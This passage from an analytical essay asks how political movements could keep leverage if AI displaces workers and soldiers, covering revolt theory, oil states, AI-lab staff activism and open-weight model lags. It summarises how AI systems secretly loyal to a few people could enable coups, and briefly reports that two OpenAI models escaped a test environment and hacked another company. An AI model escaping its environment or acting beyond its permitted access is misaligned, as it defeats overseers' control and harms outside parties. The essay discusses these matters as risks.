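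The assumption that failure leaves people with nothing matters because p would drop out of the calculation if failed rebels went back to their old lives. Any revolt with a chance of success would then be worth trying whenever θ was greater than μ. A government that could defeat every revolt would therefore still need to punish people for attempting one, or at least convince them that it would.

The model also treats millions of poor people as if they made one decision together. *Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, starts instead from a single person deciding whether to join a revolt. Her presence hardly affects the result, the benefits are distant and uncertain, and people feel losses about twice as strongly as gains of the same size. She may well stay at home even if a successful revolt would make everyone better off.

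Ova adds that people judge their lives against what they are used to. In his model, a sudden fall in living standards can make revolt seem worthwhile for roughly four to nine years, until people adapt. If the decline is slow enough, revolt never seems worthwhile, however far living standards fall. If that is right, a gradual loss of income and influence might provoke no revolt. But the claim is best treated as a hypothesis, because Ova takes the speed of adaptation from research on happiness and describes his historical examples as illustrations rather than a test.

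There is also reason to doubt that elites share only as much as they must to prevent revolt. Ova reports that inequality before taxes and benefits was almost identical in the United States and Finland in 2019, with Gini coefficients of 0.505 and 0.512 (0 means everyone has the same income, and 1 means one person has all of it). After taxes and benefits, the coefficients were 0.395 and 0.273. Differences in pensions and employment complicate the comparison, as Ova says, but a much greater threat of revolt in Finland seems unlikely to explain the gap. Elections, parties and unions probably account for more of it.

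A revolutionary threat seldom lasts. In the published version of *A Theory of Political Transitions*, Acemoglu and Robinson note that sharing income today doesn't guarantee that the elite will share it once the threat has passed. Granting the vote makes the promise more believable, because people can still vote after they leave the streets. But democracy redistributes more income than elite rule does, which gives the elite a motive to overthrow it. Automated forces could make revolts harder and coups easier, which would give the elite less reason to grant the vote and less reason to respect the result.

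### Did fear of revolution spread the vote?

Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the world, unite!*, tested the theory on European countries between 1820 and 1938. They looked at revolutionary events in neighbouring countries, which can give a ruler a new reason to fear revolution even when his own subjects are quiet. Checking only whether unrest in a country came before reform there would be misleading, since people may protest because they already expect reform, or an economic slump may cause both.

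William II of the Netherlands reacted this way in March 1848. As revolution spread from Paris into the German states, he suddenly agreed to a liberal constitution and remarked that he had gone from very conservative to very liberal in 24 hours.

In two samples of countries, Aidt and Jensen found robust evidence consistent with the theory that the threat of revolution led governments to extend the vote. They also found some evidence that war triggered reform. Their results fit Przeworski's conclusion that poorer men mostly won the vote through the threat of unrest.

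However, news of a revolution abroad can spread the revolutionaries' ideas and encourage reformers already in parliament, as well as frighten a king, so some of what looks like fear may have been persuasion. The evidence is also about how people gained the vote, and we can learn much less from it about what allows them to keep it.

To the extent that rulers acted out of fear, they feared that crowds might win because human guards could change sides. In Paris in February 1848, much of the National Guard sided with the protesters. A king elsewhere could have been less alarmed by this if his own army would never do the same.

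### What oil states can show

Kulveit and his co-authors use rentier states to illustrate what happens when a government doesn't need its people's taxes. The best-known statistical test of the idea is *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), by the political scientist Michael Ross. He studied 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those relying more heavily on oil exports tended to be less democratic, even after he accounted for income and other differences. The pattern also held outside the Middle East. Ross found some evidence that low taxes and generous public spending reduce people's demand for a say in government, and that oil money pays for stronger security forces.

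Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disagreed in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011). Comparisons between countries can easily mislead, because a country like Saudi Arabia differs from Denmark in many ways besides oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed each country over time, in some cases from as early as 1800, and asked whether it became less democratic as it relied more on oil and minerals. In general it didn't, and in some of their tests resource wealth was associated with more democracy.

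Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil's effect on politics changed in the 1970s. Before then, foreign companies took much of the profit. Governments in many countries then took over production and kept far more of the money, and from that point oil does seem to have made a move to democracy less likely. If Ross and Andersen are right, oil does little harm to democracy until the government collects the income from it. That would make the comparison with AI more worrying, since a government could also collect a great deal of income from AI.

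Norway's democracy did not weaken after it found oil, which makes it the usual counterexample to the claim that oil income undermines democracy. Norwegian men had the vote by 1898 and women by 1913, long before oil companies found a large field in Norwegian waters in 1969. The state taxed the oil heavily, took a share in production and from 1996 saved money in a fund that invests abroad. Norway's experience suggests that strong institutions can survive a large unearned income if they are in place before the money arrives. But the government never stopped needing Norwegians, who still pay high taxes and work in its ministries, hospitals and army.

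The analogy with oil states is also limited because their rulers still depend on human soldiers. After protesters brought down the presidents of Tunisia and Egypt in early 2011, King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia announced about $130 billion of spending on housing, jobs and benefits. He did not need his subjects' taxes, but he apparently worried that they might protest too. The statistics on oil therefore probably understate how much influence people would lose if their government needed neither taxpayers nor soldiers.

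### Votes, courts and public ownership

Votes and court rulings are formal powers, which people hold under the law even if nobody needs their work. Pensioners do little paid work, but politicians listen to them because they vote. Owners of AI companies also depend on formal power. A shareholder can't personally defend a data centre, but her legal title to part of it is valuable because courts and police will enforce it. If her rights can survive after AI replaces human workers, perhaps citizens' rights can too.

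AI could even make formal power more reliable. Human soldiers sometimes follow a popular general instead of the constitution, but engineers could in principle build automated forces that obey only lawful orders. Much would depend on who could change their instructions and whether anyone outside the government could inspect them. Such forces would also enforce unjust laws that a conscript might refuse to enforce.

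This reply depends on institutions lasting even when the people they protect have no leverage. The comparison between shareholders and citizens is weaker than it looks, because a shareholder's company still produces something the government wants. A government might lose investment or computing power if it cancelled shareholders' rights, but it might lose nothing by cancelling an election.

Property has not always protected its owners from economic change. Kulveit and colleagues mention Beren Millidge's argument that England's landed aristocrats lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution, despite starting from a strong position. The change was slow, though, and the House of Lords could still veto most legislation until 1911.

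A government could also tax AI companies or own part of them, and pay everybody an income from the proceeds. Kulveit and his co-authors support progressive taxes on AI revenue, but they warn that people who live on government payments depend on the government, whereas a government funded by its people's taxes depends on them. The income would protect people from poverty, but it would also give the state leverage over them, because officials could threaten to stop the payments.

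Carvalho doubts that basic income payments would ever start. Elites supported public schools and health care partly because they needed capable workers, and he thinks they would have no such reason to support a basic income. He also expects most countries to have trouble taxing AI companies based in the United States. A company could register its intellectual property in a tax haven and charge its own foreign subsidiaries for using it, so that it reported little profit in the countries where its customers were.

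Alaska gives some idea of how such payments fare where people can vote. It has no personal income tax, and since 1982 it has paid residents a yearly dividend from a fund built up with oil money. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half because the state was short of money, and the state supreme court later ruled that he could. In 2018 voters elected a successor who had promised larger dividends, although the legislature has often paid less than he wanted. Elections gave Alaskans some influence over the size of the payment, even though the court did not protect it. However, the United States still needed Alaskans to work, pay federal taxes and serve in the armed forces.

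The government could instead give every citizen shares in AI companies. This would make people less dependent on yearly budget decisions, but shares are legal rights too, and a government that no longer feared its citizens could cancel them. Like voting, public ownership and taxation depend on institutions that keep working even when citizens have no leverage over the government.

Carvalho's own proposals have the same weakness. He wants competition authorities to limit how much of the economy any person or company can control, and he would choose some legislators by lot, a practice called sortition. People chosen at random would be less likely to share the interests of the AI industry. But the legislature would still need somebody to carry out its decisions when the industry objected.

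### What people might still withhold

Other replies to the argument identify something that AI companies or governments would still need, so they do not rely on goodwill. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) suggest that people could withhold information. AI developers train their systems on articles, research, artwork and records of how people use their products. One journalist who refuses to let a company use her articles achieves almost nothing, because the company has millions of others. Copying information also costs so little that competition pushes its price towards zero.

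An organisation representing most of a country's journalists would be in a stronger position. It could refuse access to new reporting until a developer agreed to pay for it or accepted limits on its use. Vincent and colleagues want researchers, artists and ordinary users to form similar groups and appoint trusted representatives to negotiate for them. These groups would also have to stop developers from getting the same material elsewhere. Competition law is another obstacle, since it often prohibits independent sellers from agreeing on terms. Vincent and colleagues call on governments to clarify or change the rules so that this kind of bargaining is legal.

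A data strike can withhold only new information, because developers keep what they have already collected. Their need for new human data could also shrink. Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016 after learning first from records of human games and then by playing against itself tens of millions of times. A year later its successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned without any human games and beat the 2016 version 100 games to 0.

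A program can judge its own play in Go because the rules determine who won, but it cannot work out without being told what happened at last night's council meeting or whether people enjoyed a film. Carvalho says that AI systems trained on AI-generated text get worse quickly, and he expects private collections of human data to become more valuable as developers exhaust the public internet. Developers nevertheless widely use machine-generated training data. The need for human information may last longest in subjects such as local news and personal taste, but it is hard to know how much people could gain by withholding it.

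Withholding data also depends partly on institutions. If courts allowed developers to take new articles without permission, or to record everything through cameras and household devices, people would have nothing left to withhold. A government with an automated army might not care much about the courts or the withheld data.

Replacement could also be slow or incomplete. When Carvalho wrote in January 2025, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made 92% of the world's most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, made the equipment for printing them. The engineers who keep those factories running have much of what Silver called workplace power. They could slow AI development everywhere by stopping work. But an employer could try to keep them loyal with high pay, and they might have little interest in using their position to help anyone else.

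Leverage does not necessarily fall in proportion to employment. Suppose a business has 20 essential tasks, each needing 50 people. If AI takes over 19 of them, the workforce falls from 1,000 to 50, but those 50 people can still halt the whole business by stopping work. They have as much leverage as before, as long as nobody can replace them. The other 950 have lost their leverage completely, and the last 50 will lose theirs when AI can do the remaining task.

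People might also become easier to replace. Carvalho imagines a school pupil who reads that AI can beat 85% of people in programming contests and decides that learning to program isn't worth the effort. If many pupils make the same choice, AI might beat 95% of the next generation without having improved. Employers would then have more reason to use AI, and the next pupils would have less reason to learn. This is speculation, and some people have responded to AI by getting better. Go players changed how they played after studying AlphaGo's moves, and in 2023 a human player beat a leading Go program by exploiting a weakness that another program had found.

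As long as employers and governments need a large number of people, those people have leverage and don't have to trust institutions to protect them. They may lose that leverage with little warning. In a simplified model by Kulveit and colleagues, wages rise early in automation, then collapse before AI can do every task. Workers who judged their bargaining power by their pay would think it was growing until shortly before they lost it.

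## What can a movement do if a few people hold power?

If AI systems replace most workers, soldiers and officials, somebody will presumably give those systems orders. In her 80,000 Hours profile of extreme power concentration, Rose Hadshar worries that it could be a handful of people. They might seize existing institutions, become too rich for those institutions to control, or interfere with what everybody else knows. A movement's options would depend on which of these happened, because each would leave different institutions intact.

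### How a few people could gain control

A coup normally needs many accomplices. Officers have to pass on orders, soldiers have to follow them, and the rest of the army has to stay in its barracks. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that AI could replace these accomplices. A head of state could commission military AI systems that obey him instead of the law. A company could sell the government AI systems that are secretly loyal to the company's executives. Or a small group could keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover or hack into an army's machines. The force need not be large. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes taken over a country by persuading other forces not to intervene.

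A coup captures only one government. The new rulers may cancel elections or keep them for show, but other countries still have their own armies, markets and AI, and campaigners there can still lobby.

A company would take longer to gain power by growing rich. Suppose, for illustration, that a company with a monopoly on the best AI starts with 10% of world output and grows by 50% a year, while everybody else grows by 5%. It would have half of world output after a little over six years and 99% after about nineteen. For the first six years, the rest of the world combined would be richer than the company and, by acting together, could tax it, sue it or refuse to sell it chips. Elections and courts might continue throughout, but eventually no government could make the company obey their decisions. The calculation assumes that the company keeps its monopoly and its faster growth the whole time,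 which rivals would do their best to prevent.

A few people could hold power by interfering with what others know, while leaving every institution in place. In a December 2025 interview with the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi, Hadshar said she didn't expect the United States to take away the vote. She imagined political parties choosing candidates with the help of AI systems that favoured the technology companies running them. Candidates would compete to offer the most generous state payments, and voters would accept this because they were getting richer. Meanwhile, a few oligarchs would decide foreign policy and investment. Campaigners could still hold meetings and stand for office, but they would struggle to find out what the oligarchs had decided. Hadshar thinks narrower groups, such as journalists and Supreme Court judges, may be a more important check than the public, so it matters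 where those groups get their information.

| Route | What stays in place | Who might still respond to a movement | What would end this |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grab | Foreign states and firms; elections and courts if the rulers find them useful | Foreign governments, remaining staff and officers, the rulers themselves | Automated forces that need no human help, and no strong rival abroad |
| Economic dominance | Elections and courts; at first, rival firms and states | Legislators, judges and worried competitors | One firm or country richer than all the others together |
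| Interference with knowledge | Every institution, at least on paper | Journalists, judges and officials with independent information | Everybody relying on the same biased AI systems |

These routes would probably overlap. A rich company can buy influence over the news, and people who are confused about what is happening may not notice preparations for a coup.

### Why small coalitions reward their own members

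Rulers who don't face elections usually still have to satisfy supporters. *The Logic of Political Survival* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2003) builds a theory around this, and *The Logic of Political Survival Revisited* (Zeilberger, 2024) restates and extends it. In this theory, the selectorate is everyone who might influence the choice of leader. The winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the leader must keep to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is roughly the electorate, and the coalition is enough voters to win. In a military dictatorship, the coalition may be a few dozen generals.

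A leader can spend money on public goods, which benefit everyone, or on private rewards for the coalition of supporters he needs to stay in power. Suppose a ruler has 900 million to spend and could use it to clean the air, which would be worth 3,000 to each resident. If he needs a million supporters, sharing out the money would give them only 900 each, so they would rather have clean air. If he needs 1,000 supporters, they could have 900,000 each, so they would rather have the money. A coalition of 300,000 would value the two options equally. Nobody has to be especially greedy for this to happen, and the opinions of people outside the coalition make no difference.

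A ruler can also cheaply keep a small coalition loyal if its members come from a large selectorate. A challenger can offer them a large payment for changing sides, but can't credibly promise to keep them on afterwards. If the new leader will need 1,000 people and can pick them from a million, a defector has about one chance in 1,000 of being among them. The members therefore accept less from the ruler than the challenger offers, and the ruler spends the rest as he likes. Zeilberger points out that this advantage disappears if members feel equally unsure of their places under the present ruler, perhaps because he keeps purging his allies. The ruler then has to match the challenger's whole offer.

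Researchers dispute the statistical evidence for the theory. In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival* (2008), Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone argued that the original tests had not properly separated coalition size from other features of democracy, and that many of the results disappeared when this was corrected.

If the theory is broadly right, most movements would do badly under a small coalition. Clean air and a free press are public goods, and a ruler with 1,000 supporters has little reason to provide them unless those supporters want them. AI could shrink the coalition by replacing the soldiers, officials and engineers whose support the ruler used to need. As it shrank from a million people to 1,000 or even ten, the ruler would have less reason to spend money on everybody else.

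But if the coalition disappeared, the theory would no longer predict much. A ruler whom nobody can remove has no supporters to reward and no challenger to outbid, so he can spend the whole budget on whatever he wants. A movement would have no leverage over him, but he could grant its wishes without anyone's permission. This assumes that his AI systems obey every order. If they refused some orders, he could do only what they accepted, much as if they belonged to the coalition.

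### Changing a ruler's mind

Frederick the Great of Prussia could be persuaded, but his critics had no way to hold him to what he had written. Within days of becoming king in 1740, he abolished torture, except for a few crimes such as treason. Writers such as Christian Thomasius had argued against torture for decades, and nobody could force the new king to agree. That autumn Voltaire published a book by Frederick that criticised princes who went to war for glory. In December Frederick invaded Silesia, and he later admitted that he had done so partly to make a name for himself.

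Persuading a ruler also requires access to him. Frederick read philosophers and wrote to them. A ruler after the transition might get most of his advice from AI systems, and 80,000 Hours warns that such advice could subtly favour the companies that built the systems. The ruler might then see campaigners' arguments only in a hostile summary.

A movement could influence powerful people more easily before any of them held absolute power, while the likely candidates were still executives and politicians who gave interviews and answered letters. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends trying to ensure that the people with most power over the development of superintelligence are responsible, competent and accountable. However, people may behave well partly because others can hold them to account, so their earlier conduct is an imperfect guide to what they would do once nobody could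 stop them.

### Setting rivals against each other

King Leopold II of Belgium ruled the Congo as his private possession from 1885. His agents forced villagers to collect rubber, and took hostages, mutilated people or killed them when they didn't collect enough. Congolese people rebelled repeatedly but could not overthrow him. In Britain a shipping clerk, E. D. Morel, noticed that ships came back from the Congo full of rubber and ivory but went out carrying mostly guns and ammunition. In 1904 he helped found the Congo Reform Association, which lobbied the British and American governments and embarrassed Leopold in Belgium. The Belgian state took the colony away from him in 1908, although forced labour continued.

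King Leopold II had almost absolute power over the Congolese, but he needed other governments to recognise his rule and Belgian politicians to tolerate it, so campaigners could put pressure on him through both. Campaigners could use similar pressure against rulers who had seized one country with the help of AI. They would lose that option if one country or company outgrew all the rest.

Rivals sometimes compete to look more responsible, but this doesn't always make them keep their promises in full. On 12 September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company would follow its competitor Anthropic in giving outside safety evaluators more access, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes this as a pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees,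 and argues that OpenAI hasn't kept it. In November the company signed agreements with four organisations. They will see some unreleased models and training data, but only for short pilot projects, without access to internal messages and with limits on whom they can talk to. None will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

Competition can make restraint harder, since a company that slows down may lose its lead to one that doesn't. 80,000 Hours hopes that today's powerful people will resist extreme concentration, because most of them would lose out to whoever won. Hadshar worries that AI could make many of them so much richer that they wouldn't bother to resist.

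A movement also needs to offer something that those in power want. A politician who is slightly behind in a close election may badly want its members' votes, but a ruler who relies on AI workers and AI soldiers would probably value another data centre more than the movement's support.

### Staff who can still refuse

AI companies still need people, particularly those who know how to build the most advanced systems. Reis (2025), in *AI Workers, Geopolitics, and Algorithmic Collective Action*, attributes their bargaining power partly to high demand for their scarce skills. Some have pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to 72news.ru's *Специалисты по искусственному интеллекту подняли бунт в ведущих ИИ-компаниях* (2026), a Russian summary of an Axios report. The summary also credits researchers with helping to move OpenAI from resisting regulation to working more closely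 with lawmakers in several American states.

In 2018 Google was using AI to analyse drone footage for the US Department of Defense's Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter asking the company to stay out of war, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google announced that it would not renew the contract, then published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. The contract was reportedly worth only about $9 million at first, although executives hoped for much more later, so Google had less to lose by giving it up than by losing valuable engineers.

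The Pentagon continued the project with other suppliers, and Google dropped its pledge on weapons in 2025. Google has also become less tolerant of employee protests. After employees occupied its offices in April 2024 over a cloud computing contract with Israel, it fired about 50 people and kept the contract. Reis sees some evidence that AI companies now do more military work with less resistance from their staff.

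OpenAI's employees had far more success in November 2023, but they were trying to reinstate their chief executive. The board dismissed Altman on 17 November, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered jobs to employees who left. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned and Altman returned. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, eventually supported Altman's return after reportedly playing a key role in his removal, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*.

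The employees could all have quit within days, and they had somewhere else to go. Many also stood to make money from a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Whatever their reasons, they defeated the board that was supposed to oversee Altman. An AI company's staff may have quite different aims from the outsiders who hope they will restrain it.

In July 2026 employees of several companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to control the pace of AI research automation. Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, reported 1,134 signatures on the first day. By the autumn there were 1,386, according to Jasmine Wang, an OpenAI researcher quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. Wang guessed that this was 8–10% of all staff at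 the leading AI companies, which would imply a total of roughly 14,000 to 17,000 staff.

The letter's signatories wanted the ability to slow AI development if necessary, but did not call for a pause. This allowed people with quite different views to sign, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*. One Google employee, Danny Sawyer, thought deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI also signed. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, helped organise the letter, so it was partly the work of outside campaigners.

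The signatories relied mainly on persuasion and, unlike OpenAI's staff in 2023, did not threaten to leave. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at a rival company, said he signed because the statement helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate.

Gold (2026) reports in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* that OpenAI and Anthropic both responded favourably to the employees' letter, and that Altman said AI companies might have to pace development. It is hard to know how much the letter influenced these responses, because a week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, which gave executives a separate reason to worry.

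The US government, to which the letter was addressed, has been less receptive. Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială* reports that the Trump administration and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, oppose a slowdown. thezvi's *AI #197* reports that in December Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei, published a five-part proposal for AI legislation, and OpenAI suggested a way to measure progress that might help with pacing. But the podcaster Wiblin says in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* that Anthropic had been quietly circulating a draft bill that would make it very hard for the government to halt the training of a dangerous model. Officials would have to prove an imminent risk in court, and any order would expire after 45 days. If Wiblin is right, Anthropic tried to make it difficult to use one of the tools for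 slowing AI that Amodei had asked for.

OpenAI dismissed Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. All three say the company used a pretext to punish them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI says they mishandled sensitive information and, in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), denies that the dismissals had anything to do with safety concerns. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, the three researchers write that 394 OpenAI employees signed the July letter and that their former colleagues have become afraid to speak. Outsiders can't tell which account is true, but the dismissals could make employees more cautious either way.

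The disagreements have continued. In late November, *OpenAI and Anthropic Employees Are Reportedly Clashing With Company Leaders* (Wright, 2026) described employees who suspected that their leaders cared too much about winning the race to worry about safety. Some wanted to halt all new training. Wiblin thinks staff pressure has achieved a remarkable amount for the effort involved, partly because companies fear losing talent. The cases above mostly support him when the company had little to lose by giving way or when nearly everybody threatened to leave. Companies would have a lot to lose by stopping the race, and no large group of staff has yet threatened to leave over it.

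### When AI does the staff's work

The July letter says that leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. If they are, the signatories could soon lose their leverage.

A company whose AI could take over the research within days would lose little if its researchers resigned, just as an employer loses little from a strike if machines can do the strikers' work. The company might then rather let researchers resign than make concessions, particularly if the people who leave are the ones who complain most.

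Employees who can't stop a project would still know things that outsiders don't, and may be able to warn a journalist, a regulator or a rival government. This only works while somebody outside is strong enough to act on the warning, and automation would leave fewer people able to give one. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, but a secret AI project might need a few dozen, whom its leaders could choose for their loyalty.

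Some insiders also have legal powers. A director can vote to dismiss a chief executive even if AI does all the research. OpenAI's directors dismissed their chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, but the staff made them back down. If the workforce had been automated, the directors might have won, as long as the AI systems took orders from the board and not from Altman.

### One ruler or everyone?

Concentrated power could also help a cause, if someone who supported it ended up in charge. Suppose that 30% of people want to keep land wild and nobody else cares. If everyone had equal influence, 30% of the land would stay wild. If one person chosen at random decided everything, there would be a 30% chance that all of it stayed wild and a 70% chance that none did, so the average would still be 30%.

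However, the better arrangement for a movement may depend on how much partial success achieves, rather than on the average. If protecting 30% of the land is enough to save 70% of species, sharing power saves 70% for certain, while a single ruler saves an average of only 30%. A single ruler is better for a cause that needs complete success, such as eliminating a weapon that any one country could use to destroy the others. A 30% share of power would achieve nothing, but a sympathetic ruler might eliminate the weapon entirely.

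Rulers aren't chosen at random, and the people who fight hardest for power may be unusually ruthless. Suppose 10% of people are ruthless, and only 5% of them support the cause, compared with about 33% of everyone else. Overall support is still 30%. The table shows what happens as ruthlessness becomes more of an advantage in gaining power. All the numbers are invented.

| How likely a ruthless person is to become ruler, compared with anyone else | Chance of a ruthless ruler | Chance that the ruler supports the cause |
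|---|---|---|
| Equally likely | 10% | 30% |
| 5 times as likely | 36% | 23% |
| 20 times as likely | 69% | 14% |
| 100 times as likely | 92% | 7% |

If everyone had equal influence, the cause would get 30% in every row. Selection would also make ordinary campaigning less useful. If advocates raised public support from 30% to 40% by winning over only people who are not ruthless, the cause would gain ten percentage points under equal influence. With one ruler and a twentyfold advantage for ruthless people, the chance of a sympathetic ruler would rise only from 14% to 17%. Campaigners might do better to concentrate on the few people with a serious chance of taking power.

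If the people who gain power tend to be ruthless, the effect on a movement depends on its cause. Ruthless people may be as likely as anyone else to care about space exploration, in which case this tendency would make no difference to it, but they may be more enthusiastic than most about military strength.

Nobody has measured how strong such selection would be. 80,000 Hours thinks people willing to seize power would quite likely have other bad traits, but it also considers that somebody might take power reluctantly, to stop a dangerous race. How someone gains power probably matters too. Somebody who stages a coup has chosen to break the rules, whereas the founder of a company that outgrew its rivals may only have been ambitious and lucky.

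### Could a secure ruler afford to be generous?

80,000 Hours mentions two further reasons why life under such a ruler might turn out all right, although it does not find them especially convincing. Autocrats censor and torture people partly because they fear losing power, and a ruler certain to keep it would no longer have that reason. Generosity would also be cheap, because even a small share of a much larger economy could make everyone richer.

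A ruler who did not need human labour would have one less reason for cruelty. Leopold's agents terrorised villagers to make them collect rubber, work that machines could do instead. But a ruler might still hurt people out of spite or fanaticism, or take land that they needed. He might also feel safe only if he watched everyone and punished the first sign of resistance.

There is little historical evidence about how completely secure rulers behave, because hardly any have existed. 80,000 Hours cites the Khmer Rouge, who killed about a quarter of Cambodia's people between 1975 and 1979, as an example of what unchecked power can do. But the Khmer Rouge's leaders saw enemies everywhere, including in their own party, so their crimes are better evidence of how rulers act when they are frightened than when they are secure.

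The stronger objection is that nothing would oblige a generous ruler to stay generous. If there is a 1% chance each year that he changes his mind or somebody worse replaces him, the chance that his generosity lasts 70 years is only about 50%. AI might reduce this uncertainty by carrying out his wishes long after his death, but it would also preserve his mistakes. For example, a kind Roman emperor with such AI might have fed everyone but kept slavery forever.

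A ruler who wanted to give people a say as well as an income would have to let somebody else block his decisions, for example by building AI forces that obeyed a court even when he disagreed. That would end his absolute power, which few rulers have given up without pressure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI begins to improve itself very rapidly. Until then, nobody knows who will come out ahead, so even the strongest competitors have some reason to want protection from the winner.

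## Does advocacy shape outcomes if power stays widely held?

Power could stay widely held even if nobody agreed to share it, because no company or government got far enough ahead of the rest to dominate them. Some campaigns would do well then, but others might do worse than under a single ruler.

### Why no one might pull ahead

Fears that one developer will leave the others behind often rest on the idea that AI could improve itself, so that a small lead grows. But each round of improvement could be smaller than the last. Suppose the first round gives a company an extra year's worth of ordinary progress, and each later round gives half as much as the one before. The company's total gain would stay below two years, however many rounds it completed. If each round instead gave 20% more than the last, ten rounds would be worth about 26 years. The outcome depends on how quickly new ideas get harder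 to find and how long research has to wait for experiments on scarce chips. Researchers have only rough estimates of both.

For now, the leading companies' models are similarly capable. The research group Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In late May 2026, the best models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta scored within about four points of one another, and their margins of error overlapped. OpenAI had taken about eight months to improve by eight points, so four points represented roughly four months of progress. But all four companies are American, so their rivalry does little to spread power to other countries.

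Some developers also publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with suitable hardware can then run and modify the model. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model and worked out how long ago it would have matched the best model of any kind. The average lag was four months, or eight points on the index. Epoch AI counted an open model as having caught up if chance could plausibly explain the remaining difference. If the open model must score higher, the lag rises to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scored above GPT-5, released in August 2025, but below Gemini 3 Pro, released that November.

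Between January 2023 and October 2025 the average lag was three months, so open models have fallen slightly further behind. The true gap may be larger than four months, because open models tend to do worse on private tests and leading companies sometimes hold back their best systems.

The lag also varies by skill. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), found that the best open models were 4 to 7 months behind at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated the lag at 6–7 months. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, judged that GLM-5.2, the best open model in the British tests, was still significantly less capable at hacking than the strongest closed American models.

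These measurements compare what models can do, which is only one part of power. Suppose a neighbourhood group downloads a model as good as the one a large company uses. If the group can afford to run ten copies and the company runs a million, the company can do 100,000 times as much work. There is also a gap in training. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 and Grok 4 took roughly 10 to 120 times as much computing power to train as two leading Chinese open models, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, although its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are speculative.

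The lag also doesn't measure who owns weapons, factories or land. A country could let everyone download excellent AI while its government owned every armed drone and three families owned most of the businesses.

Open models may not stay close behind the leading ones, and even a short lag could become harmful. A four-month lag might be decisive if AI research became so fast that the leaders made years of progress in that time. Open models also depend on companies choosing to release them. Meta let people download Llama 2 in 2023, but offered Muse Spark in April 2026 only through its own servers.

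Political resistance could keep power distributed by slowing automation. In *Would democracy survive an AGI-supercharged economy?*, the journalist Chris Dorrell describes two strikes that slowed it on a small scale. American dockworkers demanded a total ban on automated gates, cranes and lorries, and won protection against fully automated equipment instead. In 2023 Hollywood screenwriters struck for nearly five months and won a contract that prevents studios from treating AI-generated text as source material. Politicians have also shown interest in restricting automation. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, called for a ban on self-driving cars and lorries. The economist Tyler Cowen expects much more opposition once AI changes daily life, but he doesn't predict who will win.

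Governments could reduce the incentive to automate by taxing labour and capital more equally. Taxes add about 25% to the cost of employing an American but only about 5% to the cost of software and equipment, according to the economist Daron Acemoglu, whom Dorrell cites. The dockworkers and screenwriters won because employers still needed them, so strikes are most likely to slow automation if workers act early.

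### Winning a majority

If elections still decide who governs, advocates can try to win a majority. Voters can matter to politicians without having jobs, as pensioners do. A law also binds people who would never have agreed to it. The American states that require cage-free eggs, for example, apply the rule to companies that made no pledge. A movement facing thousands of food companies could therefore win over one legislature instead of each company.

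Votes count how many people want something, but not how strongly they want it. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay on how people with different values might share the future, warns that a majority could ban activities it cares little about but a minority values highly. People may also vote mainly to show loyalty to a social group. These problems matter most to small movements whose members care intensely. Such movements may do better by offering the majority something in return.

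### Paying the majority to change its mind

Suppose that in a community of 100 people, 10 would each pay up to 50 to end some practice and the other 90 would each pay up to 3 to keep it. The majority would win a vote by 90 to 10. But ending the practice is worth 500 to the minority (10 × 50), and keeping it is worth only 270 to the majority (90 × 3), so both sides could gain from a deal. If the ten pay each of the others 4 to stop, they spend 360 in total, or 36 each. Each person in the majority is then better off by 1, and each person in the minority by 14. Any payment between 3 and about 5.50 per person would leave everybody better off.

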